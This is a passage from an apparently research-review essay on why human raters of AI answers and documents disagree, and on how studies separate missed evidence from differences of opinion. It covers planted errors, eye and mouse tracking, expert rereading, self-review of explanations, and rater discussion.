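A researcher could measure this by inserting the decisive passage herself. She would take pairs of answers with no known mistakes and write three versions of one answer in each pair: one that is correct, one with a false claim in the first sentence, and one with the same false claim near the end. The correct version should state that claim correctly near the end, so that it differs from the third version by a single number or word. Each rater would see one version, chosen at random, with the text blurred.

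Most of the pairs each rater judges should contain no planted error. Otherwise raters will start hunting for errors and notice more of them than they would in ordinary work.

After the vote, the researcher asks the rater what dose the answer gave, and then whether that dose is right. The researcher can then use the replies to sort the votes for an answer with a wrong dose into four groups.

| Did the cursor reach the dose? | What the rater says after voting | Why the error did not lose her vote |
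|---|---|---|
| No | Cannot give the dose | She never read it |
| Yes | Cannot give the dose | She did not notice it, or forgot it |
| Yes | Gives the dose and thinks it is right | She lacked the knowledge to see the error |
| Yes | Gives the dose and knows it is wrong | She thought other things mattered more |

Suppose 200 raters see the version with the late error, and 80 of them vote for it. The cursor record and the questions show that 44 of the 80 never reached the dose, 12 reached it but can't say what it was, 10 thought it was right, and 14 knew it was wrong. The researcher then shows all 80 the sentence, tells them the correct dose and lets them vote again. If 42 of the 56 raters in the first two groups switch, missed evidence accounts for 42 of the 80 votes. The other 14 in those groups overlooked the dose but would have forgiven it, as Ines did.

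The correct version of the answer is an important control because raters who skip the end of an answer may have already decided to vote for it. Suppose that when the dose is correct, 85% of those who skip the last paragraph and 80% of those who read it vote for the long answer. With the false dose, the figures are 85% and 15%. The gap between the two groups grows from 5 points to 70, and only the false dose can explain the increase. Few raters will skip the first sentence, so when the error is there, the share who still vote for the answer shows roughly how many either forgive the error or fail to recognise it.

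With this design, a researcher could also check, for each pair of raters who disagree, whether exactly one of them had read as far as the false claim, a comparison that PreferRead could not make.

The choice of error matters, because many false claims can't be detected by reading the answer alone. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of made-up information. One expert caught a false citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. With a checklist of error types, five found made-up citation details. The checklist prompted them to look for such errors, but they could also infer from it that such errors were likely. A cursor record would not have shown who would miss the false citations, because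 an expert can read every word of a citation without realising that the paper does not exist.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent writing and citations can also hide factual mistakes from human evaluators. A researcher should therefore plant the same errors in polished and plain answers. If raters read as far as the error equally often in both but penalize it less in the polished answer, she would still need their answers about the dose to tell whether the polish kept them from noticing the error or made them like the answer despite it.

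Planting errors in answers lets researchers measure how often raters miss a decisive passage of a given kind at a given position, but not how often real answers contain one.

### Gaze records that predict the choice

Several other studies have recorded how people look at AI outputs. Most examine whether attention reveals which output a person prefers, not why two people disagree.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used an eye tracker in a laboratory to record 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, before picking the better one. The answers averaged 58 words, and readers never fixated on about half of the words. All of these readers had at least a master's degree, so PreferRead's 55% coverage looks more like normal reading than negligence.

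Readers spent slightly longer per word on the answers that the original dataset's labellers had judged worse. The readers' own choices matched those labels only 58% of the time, so the result provides little evidence about how people read an answer they themselves reject. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not try to predict individual choices from gaze or compare readers who disagreed.

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each made 60 choices, each between two AI-generated images made from the same prompt. They looked at the two images about equally until roughly a second before choosing, when their gaze drifted towards the one they were about to pick. A model that used only the last place they looked predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. A model that used the rest of the gaze record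 was 68% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

People also switched between the images more often when they were unsure, at 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31 when they were confident. The number of switches predicted with 66% accuracy whether someone would report high confidence, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. This resembles the looping in PreferRead and supports the idea that going back and forth is a sign of hesitation.

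Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident judgments more weight when training a reward model. That could help with coin-toss votes, but it would probably make the problem of missed evidence worse. Ruth missed the false dose, so she has no reason to hesitate. Omar noticed it and might well look back and forth before he votes. Weighting by confidence would then count Ruth's vote more than Omar's.

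At least ten people judged each pair of images, so the data could help explain disagreement. The researchers did not use the data that way or examine whether people looked at particular flaws.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to predict choices under more ordinary conditions. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of 59 online workers who asked chatbots their own questions, without blurring the text. When the workers compared two answers, a model that used only the text predicted their preference correctly 55% of the time, and one that also used mouse and gaze data did so 64% of the time. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, especially for long answers, which people have to scroll through. The further someone read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it.

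The researchers then used predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the results out of ten. Predictions based on text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while predictions that included mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Mouse data is therefore useful in practice, but it can't correct for missed evidence. If Ruth never scrolls to the last paragraph, neither her vote nor her mouse record contains any objection to the dose. The workers also asked their own questions, so the study has no shared items on which they could disagree.

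Some researchers predict how people read instead of using human readers. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) improved the accuracy of reward models by more than 10% by adding the output of a model that makes such predictions. The prediction depends only on the text, so it is the same for every rater.

Training a model on real reading records could even make matters worse. De Langis and colleagues propose using the words that raters skip to teach a model which words are unimportant. In the fever question, many raters skip the last paragraph, so a model trained this way could learn to ignore the false dose.

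### Slower reading and private data

The blurred interface slows people down. In a pilot for PreferRead, 20 of the 68 people who completed a survey mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven disliked it, mostly because it slowed their reading, and eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate. De Langis and colleagues recommend paying raters more for the extra time. Without that increase, raters who are paid per item have a stronger reason to stop early.

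The interface may therefore change the reading it measures. If it makes reading harder, raters will probably skip more, but if the window helps them concentrate, they may notice more of what they read. A researcher who plants errors could check by giving some randomly chosen raters the same answers without the blur. If both groups reject the false dose equally often, the interface has probably not changed the verdicts much.

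Ordinary mouse records avoid the slowdown but raise a bigger privacy problem, because a website can collect them without a camera and without visitors noticing. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Papadopoulos and colleagues worry that somebody could infer people's preferences from their gaze to manipulate them. De Langis and colleagues note that mouse data could also reveal who a rater is, so they anonymised theirs. Removing names may not hide a rater's identity if their way of reading is distinctive.

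Even raters who agree to be recorded have reason to worry about how an employer will use the records. If a company cuts the pay of raters with low coverage, they will learn to drag the cursor over every line, and the records will no longer show what anyone read. To study missed evidence, a company often needs to keep only whether each rater reached the decisive passage, and can delete the rest of the record.

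## Re-examining disputed items

Researchers can reread the items that raters disagreed about, rather than record how the raters read them. If a careful second reading makes the right verdict obvious, at least one rater made a mistake. If the second reader can see a good case for both verdicts, the raters may simply have had different opinions. Two studies that used this method reached opposite conclusions. The one on legal documents attributed nearly all the disagreement to human error, while the one on AI answers attributed most of the disagreement to taste, style or vague requests.

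### Lawyers who disagree about relevance

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over its documents on a given subject. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within the request. Reviewers often disagree about which documents are responsive. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) asked whether these disagreements were differences of opinion or mistakes, and expected mostly differences of opinion.

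The material came from TREC 2009, a research competition in which teams searched emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents that fitted any of seven mock requests. Law students and contract lawyers first marked 49,285 documents as responsive (fitting a request) or not. The teams could appeal against any mark they thought was wrong, and a senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request made the final decision. The teams appealed against 2,976 marks, and the senior lawyers upheld 89% of the appeals.

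For each request, Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 documents that the senior lawyer had changed to responsive and up to 50 that she had changed to non-responsive, about 620 in all. One of the two researchers read each document and called it arguable if informed, reasonable people could disagree about it under the guidelines. Nearly 90% clearly supported the senior lawyer, about 5% clearly contradicted her, and about 5% were arguable.

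Many of the mistakes look embarrassing. One request covered any destruction or shredding of documents, yet a contract lawyer marked as non-responsive a January 2002 email in which the writer accepted an invitation and added, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Another reviewer marked a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues as non-responsive to a request that named fantasy football. Reviewers also made the opposite mistake, such as accepting an email for the shredding request because it used the phrase "rip it to shreds" figuratively. One email was arguable because it discussed deleting spare copies of credit approval lists, which might or might not count as destroying documents.

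Grossman and Cormack don't mention hiding the senior lawyer's decision from the second reader, so some of the agreement could be deference. In a smaller test, they did hide the earlier verdicts. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the shredding request, and Cormack reread 100 of the documents on which she had overruled the first reviewer. He disagreed with her about one and found nine arguable. Grossman then judged those ten again, in random order and without seeing any previous decisions. She kept five of her decisions, reversed three, and called the other two arguable.

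The ten documents were the most doubtful of the 100, so this does not mean that she was wrong half the time. But she had written the guidelines herself and still couldn't reproduce her own verdicts on these documents. A developer who appoints one expert to settle disputes should expect the same inconsistency on borderline items.

The 5% figure for arguable documents is probably too low. Teams had little reason to appeal a mark that could go either way, and Grossman and Cormack reread only documents from successful appeals. Arguable documents are more likely to be among the 324 failed appeals. Even if all 324 were arguable, arguable documents would make up only about 15% of the appeals, so the conclusion that most of these disputes involved a mistake seems safe. That conclusion doesn't cover disagreements that no team appealed.

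*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) includes a game to show that low agreement does not prove a question is subjective. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 T shapes and decided without a ruler which were taller than they were wide. Some pairs of players agreed on only 3 of the 25 shapes, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Yet each T's height differed from its width by more than 5%, so a ruler would have settled every case.

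### Ten causes of split preferences

Zhang and colleagues reread pairs of AI answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where raters had disagreed about which answer was better. They used 100 of these pairs from each collection to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each collection to test whether they could apply the list consistently.

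| Cause | Example of a contested pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | Two answers that interpret the request differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
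| Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe acceptable physical discipline for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say that it has no answer | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
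| Errors | An answer that recommends the wrong algorithm for a maths problem | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. They report that factors such as length, complexity and vague requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

A coder could list several causes for one pair, such as a difference in length and an error, so the shares add up to about 160% in each collection. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that errors played a part in at most 25% of pairs. With only 100 pairs in each sample, the margin of error is about seven points either way on the 14% for errors in MultiPref and about eight points on the 24% in HelpSteer2.

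The coders agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical lists of causes for a pair counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping lists, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. These scores are much higher than those of the raters whose disagreements the coders were explaining. But two coders can agree that length is a plausible cause of a dispute and both be wrong about why the raters voted as they did.

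Because the category for errors mixes mistakes that raters missed with mistakes they judged differently, missed evidence could account for all of its 14% and 24%, or for almost none. It could also be hidden in the other categories. A rater who rejects the 356-word answer about necklaces may dislike long answers, or she may have stopped reading before the advice that would have persuaded her. A coder would probably attribute her vote to length in either case.

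### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks. A lawyer decides whether an email concerns a subject that somebody else has defined, so her own preferences are irrelevant. People who compare two AI answers have to decide for themselves how much length, tone and accuracy matter, so preferences probably play a larger role in their verdicts.

The studies also used different tests for what counts as a difference of opinion. Grossman and Cormack required that somebody could reasonably defend either verdict under written guidelines. Zhang and colleagues looked for features of the answers that could explain why people preferred different ones. Under Zhang and colleagues' test, almost any disagreement could count as a difference of opinion, because almost any two answers differ in length, format or style.

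On the fever question, neither Grossman and Cormack's test nor coding by the ten causes would distinguish Ruth's oversight from Ines's considered judgment. If the developer's guidelines say that an answer with a dangerous mistake must lose, both women's votes for the long answer are errors under the test, because nobody can defend them under the guidelines. If there is no such rule, a coder who uses the ten causes would see that the answers differ in length and that one contains an error, and would list both causes whether the dissenting vote came from Ruth or from Ines.

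Even small changes to a task can change which items people dispute. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people judge AI answers in 720 conversations, with two people judging each conversation. The same people rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the answers in pairs. Overall agreement was similar (weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons), but the strongly disputed items were mostly different. Their overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items were disputed both times, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was 0.2.

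Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item. That is plausible, but the raters did each version of the task only once, so random lapses in attention could be a simpler explanation for why the disputed items changed. To show how much of the change came from the format, the researchers needed to have the same people repeat exactly the same task. Either way, the low overlap is a reason not to treat a dispute as a fixed property of the item. A coder who rereads a disputed pair and attributes the dispute to taste may be explaining a disagreement that would not have occurred on another day.

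Finally, the second readers had their own expectations and interests. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that neither of them was independent of the TREC competition, since she had settled appeals and he had taken part in it. They published the documents so that others could check their judgments. Zhang and colleagues also coded the disputes themselves, and their paper then proposes reward models for representing split votes. None of this suggests bad faith, and Grossman and Cormack found the opposite of what they expected. But people can also disagree about whether an email is arguable or whether format could explain a vote.

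### What a second reader cannot know

The phrase "human error" covers much more than missed evidence. In the game with the T shapes, the players looked at the right shapes but misjudged their proportions. Directing people's attention to the right place would not fix errors like these.

The shredding email is not a clear case of missed evidence either. It is only two sentences long, so the reviewer can't have given up long before the important word. She may have skimmed over "shredding", clicked the wrong button, or assumed the writer was going snowboarding. Rereading the email shows that her verdict was wrong under the guidelines, but not which of these happened.

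Reviewers may also disagree because one of them forgot a guideline. The guidelines for the football request excluded emails that were only about other sports, yet a first reviewer accepted one about baseball. He may have forgotten the rule, or he may not have noticed that the email was about baseball. A reminder about the rule would help only if he had forgotten it.

Second readers of preference data have the reverse problem, because they can nearly always think of a respectable reason for a vote but don't know whether the rater had that reason. Suppose a coder reads the long answer about the feverish child, notices the false dose, and decides that a rater could reasonably value the rest of the answer more. That explains Ines's vote correctly, but applying it to Ruth's would credit her with a value judgment she never made, since she didn't know the dose was false.

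Second readers also have more reason to read an item carefully than the original raters did. Grossman and Cormack knew that each document had caused a dispute. Raters usually have no such warning and may have hundreds of other items to get through. A careful second reading can therefore show whether the item contained decisive evidence, but not how likely an ordinary rater was to notice it.

### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

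Researchers can learn more about why raters disagree by asking them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for VariErr, the dataset of 500 sentence pairs on which Chew and colleagues later tested their measurement framework. For each pair, raters decided whether the second sentence must be true, must be false, or could be either, assuming the first is true. All the pairs came from a collection in which people had already disagreed.

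In the first round, four raters chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. The second round began at least a month after the first ended. Each rater saw every explanation for a pair, including her own, without the writers' names, and judged whether it made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments, four for each explanation.

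Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it for that pair accepted their own explanation in the second round. Raters accepted 89% of their own explanations, but mistakes were still common among the disagreements. Of the 500 pairs, 188 (38%) had at least one label that was an error by this rule.

In one pair, the first sentence said that the price of newspaper inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One rater said the second sentence must be false because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. A month or more later, she rejected this explanation. The words "as low as" give a minimum price and leave the maximum open. She may have overlooked them the first time, which would make this a case of missed evidence in a very short text. But she might also have read them and reasoned badly.

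Two of the other raters accepted her explanation, so relying on a majority of her peers would have given a different result. The researchers preferred each rater's own later verdict because it is closer to an admission of error and better fits the definition of missed evidence, which depends on the rater's own judgment.

Another rejected explanation was for a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia. The rater had written that both sentences suggest that the speaker does not understand, which has nothing to do with either sentence. This looks like a clerical slip, perhaps an explanation meant for another pair. The errors that raters admit to therefore still include more than missed evidence, though a written explanation makes this kind of slip possible to spot.

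Agreement between the raters rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed explanations that the raters who wrote them did not accept. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted. The 0.69 figure is less impressive than it looks, because removing labels that most raters reject is bound to increase agreement. Even after that step, each pair had an average of 1.28 different labels, so some of the variation remained after the raters reconsidered.

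The second round is more useful than simply asking people to look again, because a rater who has noticed a decisive detail can point the others to it in her explanation. A month after voting on the fever question, Ruth would learn about the false dose from Omar's explanation. If no rater had noticed the dose, no explanation would mention it, and they might all stand by their votes.

But VariErr's question would need to change for preference annotation. Ruth might explain that she preferred the long answer because it is warm and clear. That reason still makes sense after she learns about the dose, so she could accept it while regretting her vote. So a researcher should also ask whether she would still make the same choice.

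Social pressure could affect the second round too. The researchers hid the raters' names and let each work alone, but a rater could still see that three people had given the same explanation and that hers was different. She might reject a good minority view because she assumed the others knew better. The experiment had no group that judged its own explanations without seeing anybody else's, so it can't show how many rejections came from new information and how many from conformity.

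The procedure took each rater about 41 hours for the 500 pairs, or five minutes per pair. A developer could save time by using it only on the most suspicious labels. Among the 100 labels that received the least support from the other raters, 47 were errors by the researchers' rule, compared with about 15 in 100 labels chosen at random. When GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, scored the explanations instead, 46 of its 100 most suspicious labels were errors. Each list also contained more than 50 labels that at least one of the raters who chose them still defended, so neither list could replace asking those raters.

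### Highlighting the evidence for a verdict

Explanations in the raters' own words can be vague. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) instead asked online workers to copy two or three sentences from a web page to support their verdict on whether it was relevant to a search request. Five workers judged each of 4,991 pages and were paid five cents a judgment. Experts from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, had already judged the same pages. The workers' majority verdict matched the expert's on about 80% of the pages.

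The researchers selected 200 pages on which most of the workers had disagreed with the expert. Two of the researchers first judged each page without knowing anyone else's verdict, then examined the experts' verdicts and the 1,000 verdicts from workers. The copied sentences often showed where a judgment had gone wrong.

| The request | What the worker copied | The worker's verdict | Likely explanation |
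|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations from Sun Tzu | A quotation from Sun Tzu | Definitely not relevant | Clicked too quickly or misunderstood the task |
| The website of the Wilson's Disease Association | A description of the disease | Definitely relevant | Misunderstood the request |
| How to identify a Norway spruce | A description of the tree's size and shoots | Probably not relevant | Wanted more information before calling the page relevant |
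| Any request | Text from a different page | Any | Did not do the task honestly |

In the Norway spruce example, three other workers copied text that included the same sentences, but they called the page relevant. This is good evidence that the workers all noticed the description and disagreed about whether it was enough. They may have had different personal standards or interpreted the word "relevant" differently, but they hadn't missed the evidence.

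Kutlu and colleagues sided with the experts on only 51.5% of the disputed pages. They attributed 21.5% of the experts' verdicts to human error and 20% to differences over how much or what kind of information makes a page relevant. For the workers' verdicts, the figures were 36.7% and 5.6%. The other verdicts they disagreed with had causes such as unclear requests and pages that did not load properly.

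These experts did much worse than the senior lawyers in Grossman and Cormack's study. The experts had judged each page once, while the lawyers had reviewed specific appeals and decided what their guidelines meant. The search requests were also less precise. One asked for folk remedies for a sore throat, and the expert apparently didn't count home or herbal remedies. Given a definition, the expert and the workers might not have disagreed about those pages.

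The analysis also comes close to estimating how often people miss evidence. Kutlu and colleagues concluded that workers had missed relevant content in 15% of the 1,000 verdicts, which was about two-fifths of the workers' errors. That share rose to 69% on long pages and 83% on pages that were hard to read, but misunderstanding was the main problem when a page required expert knowledge. This pattern makes sense if people skip more when there is more to read or when reading is unpleasant.

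The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks, however, because copied sentences are better evidence of what a worker noticed than of what she missed. The researchers inferred that a worker had missed something when she called a page irrelevant, copied sentences unrelated to the request, and left out clear evidence elsewhere on the page. But no sentence can prove that a page is irrelevant, so a worker who had read the decisive passage and thought it inadequate might copy the opening lines simply because she had to copy something. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that the copied text was usually unhelpful for negative verdicts, the same verdicts in which they looked for missed content.

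Copied text is more reliable for catching people who don't read at all. In the collection, 2,878 verdicts, or 11.5%, came with sentences that did not appear on the page. A computer can find these verdicts, and without the copied text some dishonest work would look like minority opinion.

The excerpts also revealed problems that the votes did not show. In 27% of cases where a worker's verdict matched the researchers' own, the match seemed accidental, for example because the worker had copied text from another page. Rereading only disputed items would miss many of these cases.

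### Highlighting in preference annotation

A developer could ask raters of AI answers to highlight the passage that decided their vote. If Omar highlights the false dose, he has noticed it. Ruth might highlight the reassuring opening of the long answer, but so might Ines, because she likes that part. The developer would learn what attracted Ruth and Ines, but not whether either of them knew about the dose.

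Asking raters for the strongest point against the answer they chose would help more. Ines could name the dose at once, but Ruth couldn't, because as far as she knows the answer has no serious problem. Unlike asking about the dose itself, this doesn't require the developer to know where the decisive passage is, so it could also work on answers whose flaws nobody has found yet.

The developer should record the vote first and hide the answers before asking. Otherwise Ruth will go back to look for a problem, find the dose, and appear to have known about it all along. Hiding the answers creates a smaller problem, because some raters who noticed the dose will have forgotten it or will name another weakness that bothers them more. A researcher could then show them the dose and ask whether they remember seeing it, though their reply would depend on their honesty as well as their memory.

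### Reasons invented afterwards

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this with 50 online raters who compared pairs of AI answers. In 200 trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the answers after the rater had chosen, so that the rejected answer appeared to be the chosen one. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap.

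Some raters who did not report a swap justified the answer they had rejected, using details from that answer. Those details can't have been their reasons for choosing the other one. Other raters gave only vague praise that could have applied to either answer. A third group also didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something of their reasons for it. Some raters may have noticed the swap without reporting it, so the experiment doesn't prove that everyone who accepted it was fooled.

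The result is a serious problem for any method that asks evaluators for their reasons afterwards. Suppose a researcher shows Ruth the long answer a week later, with the false dose highlighted, and asks why she voted for it. She may say that she saw the dose and assumed parents would check the packet. She may believe this, because it explains her vote. The researcher would then record her missed evidence as a value disagreement. Ines could cause the opposite mistake if she is embarrassed about having forgiven the dose and says she overlooked it.

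VariErr partly avoids the problem because its raters wrote their explanations while labelling. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose this design because explanations collected later may not reflect the original reasons. Kutlu and colleagues also collected the copied sentences along with the verdict. But even a reason given on the spot may come after the decision. A rater can choose an answer for its friendly tone and then look for a more respectable reason to write down. Her written reason shows that she had noticed whatever it mentions by the time she wrote it, but if it doesn't mention a false dose, we can infer very little about whether she noticed the error.

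## Adding evidence or discussion and asking again

People can invent reasons for an old vote, so a better way to learn why they cast it is to give them new information and see if they change it. This information can be background material, another rater's argument, or an AI's critique. Any of these can also push people towards a verdict without helping them notice evidence they missed.

### Rating with a range

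Background material won't settle a dispute about values, and discussion won't help people who all lack the same background. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to work out which remedy each item needs before using either. Their raters mark a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range means the rater is unsure where the item belongs, and ranges in different places mean the raters disagree.

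Suppose the scale goes from 0 to 1, and rater i's range runs from lᵢ to uᵢ. An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its N ranges:

M_a = (1/N) × Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

The disagreement score starts from the share of rater i's range that also lies inside rater j's:

overlap(i, j) = max(min(uᵢ, uⱼ) − max(lᵢ, lⱼ), 0) / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Wide ranges often overlap by accident. A range of width 0.6 in a random place would cover roughly 60% of any other range, so Chen and Zhang subtract the width of rater j's range from the overlap. They add up the results for each rater, average them over all raters, and reverse the sign so that a higher score means more disagreement:

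M_d = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [overlap(i, j) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

Suppose two raters score an answer that recommends "the usual dose" without mentioning the child's age. One marks 0.2 to 0.8 and the other marks 0.3 to 0.9. Each range is 0.6 wide, so the ambiguity score is 0.6. The ranges share 0.5 of that width, an overlap of 0.83, so the disagreement score is −(0.83 − 0.6), or −0.23. This answer needs context because its ambiguity is high and its disagreement is low. Ruth and Omar then score the long answer with the false dose. Ruth marks 0.7 to 0.9 and Omar marks 0.1 to 0.3. Ambiguity is only 0.2 and the ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement score is 0.2, and this answer needs discussion.

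If Ruth and Omar were more certain and marked narrower ranges, 0.85 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.15, the formula would lower their disagreement score to 0.05, because ranges that narrow would rarely overlap by chance anyway. A workflow that selects the highest scores may therefore miss disputes in which both sides are certain.

Chen and Zhang tested the workflow on 50 pairs of words, which raters scored for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they scored for toxicity. Five people rated each item. The context for a word pair was a sentence using each word, and the context for a comment was the earlier comment it replied to. In the rater discussions, separate groups of two or three people rated an item, saw one another's ranges, chatted, and wrote a guideline for similar cases. One guideline said that opposites such as light and dark count as similar. New raters then scored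 all the items with either the context or the guidelines.

| Change from the first round | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth of items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The four reductions were statistically significant, but neither increase met the study's threshold. Each tenth contains only five items, which the researchers chose because their scores were extreme the first time. New raters would probably have given less extreme scores even if nothing had changed. The other remedy is a rough control for this, since guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the selected items. But the difference between the two remedies was not significant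 either.

A remedy for one problem could also worsen the other. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines significantly increased ambiguity, perhaps because they made raters think of more ways words can be alike. When Chen and Zhang simulated choosing a remedy for each item, average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly.

### Confident raters who missed something

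A range measures only the doubt that a rater knows about. Ruth doesn't know she missed the dose, so her range is narrow, and the workflow sends the answer to discussion as if she and Omar had different opinions. Chen and Zhang designed the workflow for uncertainty that does not come from mistakes, and present it as an addition to ordinary error checks. That is reasonable, but a developer who is still trying to find out which disputes involve mistakes can't restrict the workflow to the ones that don't.

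Discussion could still help if somebody in the group mentions the dose. But the group produces a guideline rather than correcting what someone missed. Suppose the group writes that an answer with a dangerous mistake should lose. Ruth would accept this rule and vote for the long answer again, because she doesn't know the rule applies to it. Ines would have to change her vote, although she had missed nothing. The guideline would override the value disagreement, and Ruth still wouldn't know about the evidence she missed.

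The study also used different people before and after each remedy, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Groups with one dissenter

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 online workers judge texts, discuss their disagreements and then judge the same texts again. In the more objective of two tasks, workers followed a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. In the more subjective task, they decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews on which five earlier raters had split three to two.

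Each worker first classified ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported each verdict. Software then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter. The members could see one another's highlights while they discussed the text in a chat window beside it. They came back an hour later for a second round. Finally, each member privately chose one of the two categories or declared the case "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same category. Some people dropped out, so 102 of the 308 groups in the analysis were pairs.

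Workers also chose from six possible reasons for the disagreement, before and after the discussion. The table shows how the reasons they chose afterwards related to the outcome.

| Reason | What it means | Relation to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective case | The answer depends on personal taste | Agreement much less likely |
| Fuzzy definition | People define sarcasm or the relation differently | Agreement less likely |
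| Contradictory evidence | Parts of the text point in opposite directions | Agreement less likely |
| Important details | The text contains details that others could easily miss | No clear relation |
| Missing context | The text leaves out something relevant | Agreement no more likely, but more often correct |
| Expertise needed | Someone more knowledgeable might see more in the text | Agreement no less likely, but less often correct |

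Other things being equal, the odds of agreement in a group where everyone called the case subjective were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. Schaekermann and colleagues do not report what share of cases was resolved in each task. In their statistical model, groups discussing sarcasm were slightly more likely to agree than groups discussing the sentences, though the difference could be due to chance. The model accounts for subjectivity and fuzzy definitions separately, so this comparison reflects only the remaining differences between the tasks and doesn't show that sarcasm is easier to settle.

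The link between subjectivity and failure to agree fits the idea that value disagreements remain after discussion. But workers gave their final reasons just after their final verdicts, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

"Important details" is the reason closest to missed evidence, so it's surprising that it did not predict agreement. Some workers clearly had overlooked things. One said that the group had pointed out parts of the sentence that others had missed, and another reread a review and realised it was all a joke. But the option is worded to cover details that people could miss, so workers could choose it even if nobody in their group had missed one. A better question for each member would be "Did anyone show you something you had not noticed?"

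Discussion made people more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Neither of two small comparison groups became significantly more accurate. One group of 24 workers only reconsidered their verdicts, and the other group of 26 saw how others had voted but did not discuss the case. The improvement therefore seems to come from what people told one another.

### One counterargument at a time

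Live discussion is hard to organise because everyone has to be online at the same time. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with stored arguments. A worker first gives a verdict ("assess"). Some workers then write down their reasoning ("justify"). When a later worker gives the opposite verdict, the software shows her that reasoning and lets her change her verdict ("reconsider").

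Workers had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place, and they could assume that national leaders had lived in their countries. One sentence said that Bush and "his secretary of state" had shown little interest in compromise proposals that the United States needed to press for. A good argument pointed to those four words, which imply that Bush was president and therefore had lived in the United States. A poor one said only "He was president," which readers had to take on trust because it cited no evidence from the sentence.

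Workers who only assessed the sentences were right 59% of the time, while those who assessed, justified and reconsidered were right 71% of the time. But the second group had already reached 66% before seeing any counterargument, so the counterarguments account for at most five points of the 12-point difference. The rest may be because having to write a justification made workers read more carefully, or because less careful workers gave up on the longer task.

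Counterarguments could also mislead. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after a good argument. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading better-written arguments by the researchers, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the share of changes that led to the right answer did not differ significantly.

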